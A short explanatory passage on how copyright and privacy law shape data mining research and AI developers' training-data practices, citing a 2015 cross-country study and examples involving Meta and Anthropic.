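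The law seems to affect how much data mining researchers do. In 2015 the economist Christian Handke and two colleagues compared academic publications across countries and found that data mining made up a smaller share of research where it required copyright owners' express consent. Countries with such rules may differ in other ways, and companies can rent foreign servers more easily than universities can move abroad.

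Developers have also changed what they collect in response to the law. In June 2024, Meta paused its plan to train on Europeans' public posts after the Irish privacy regulator objected, but it went ahead the following year. Anthropic switched from pirated books to purchased ones for legal reasons, without having to leave California.
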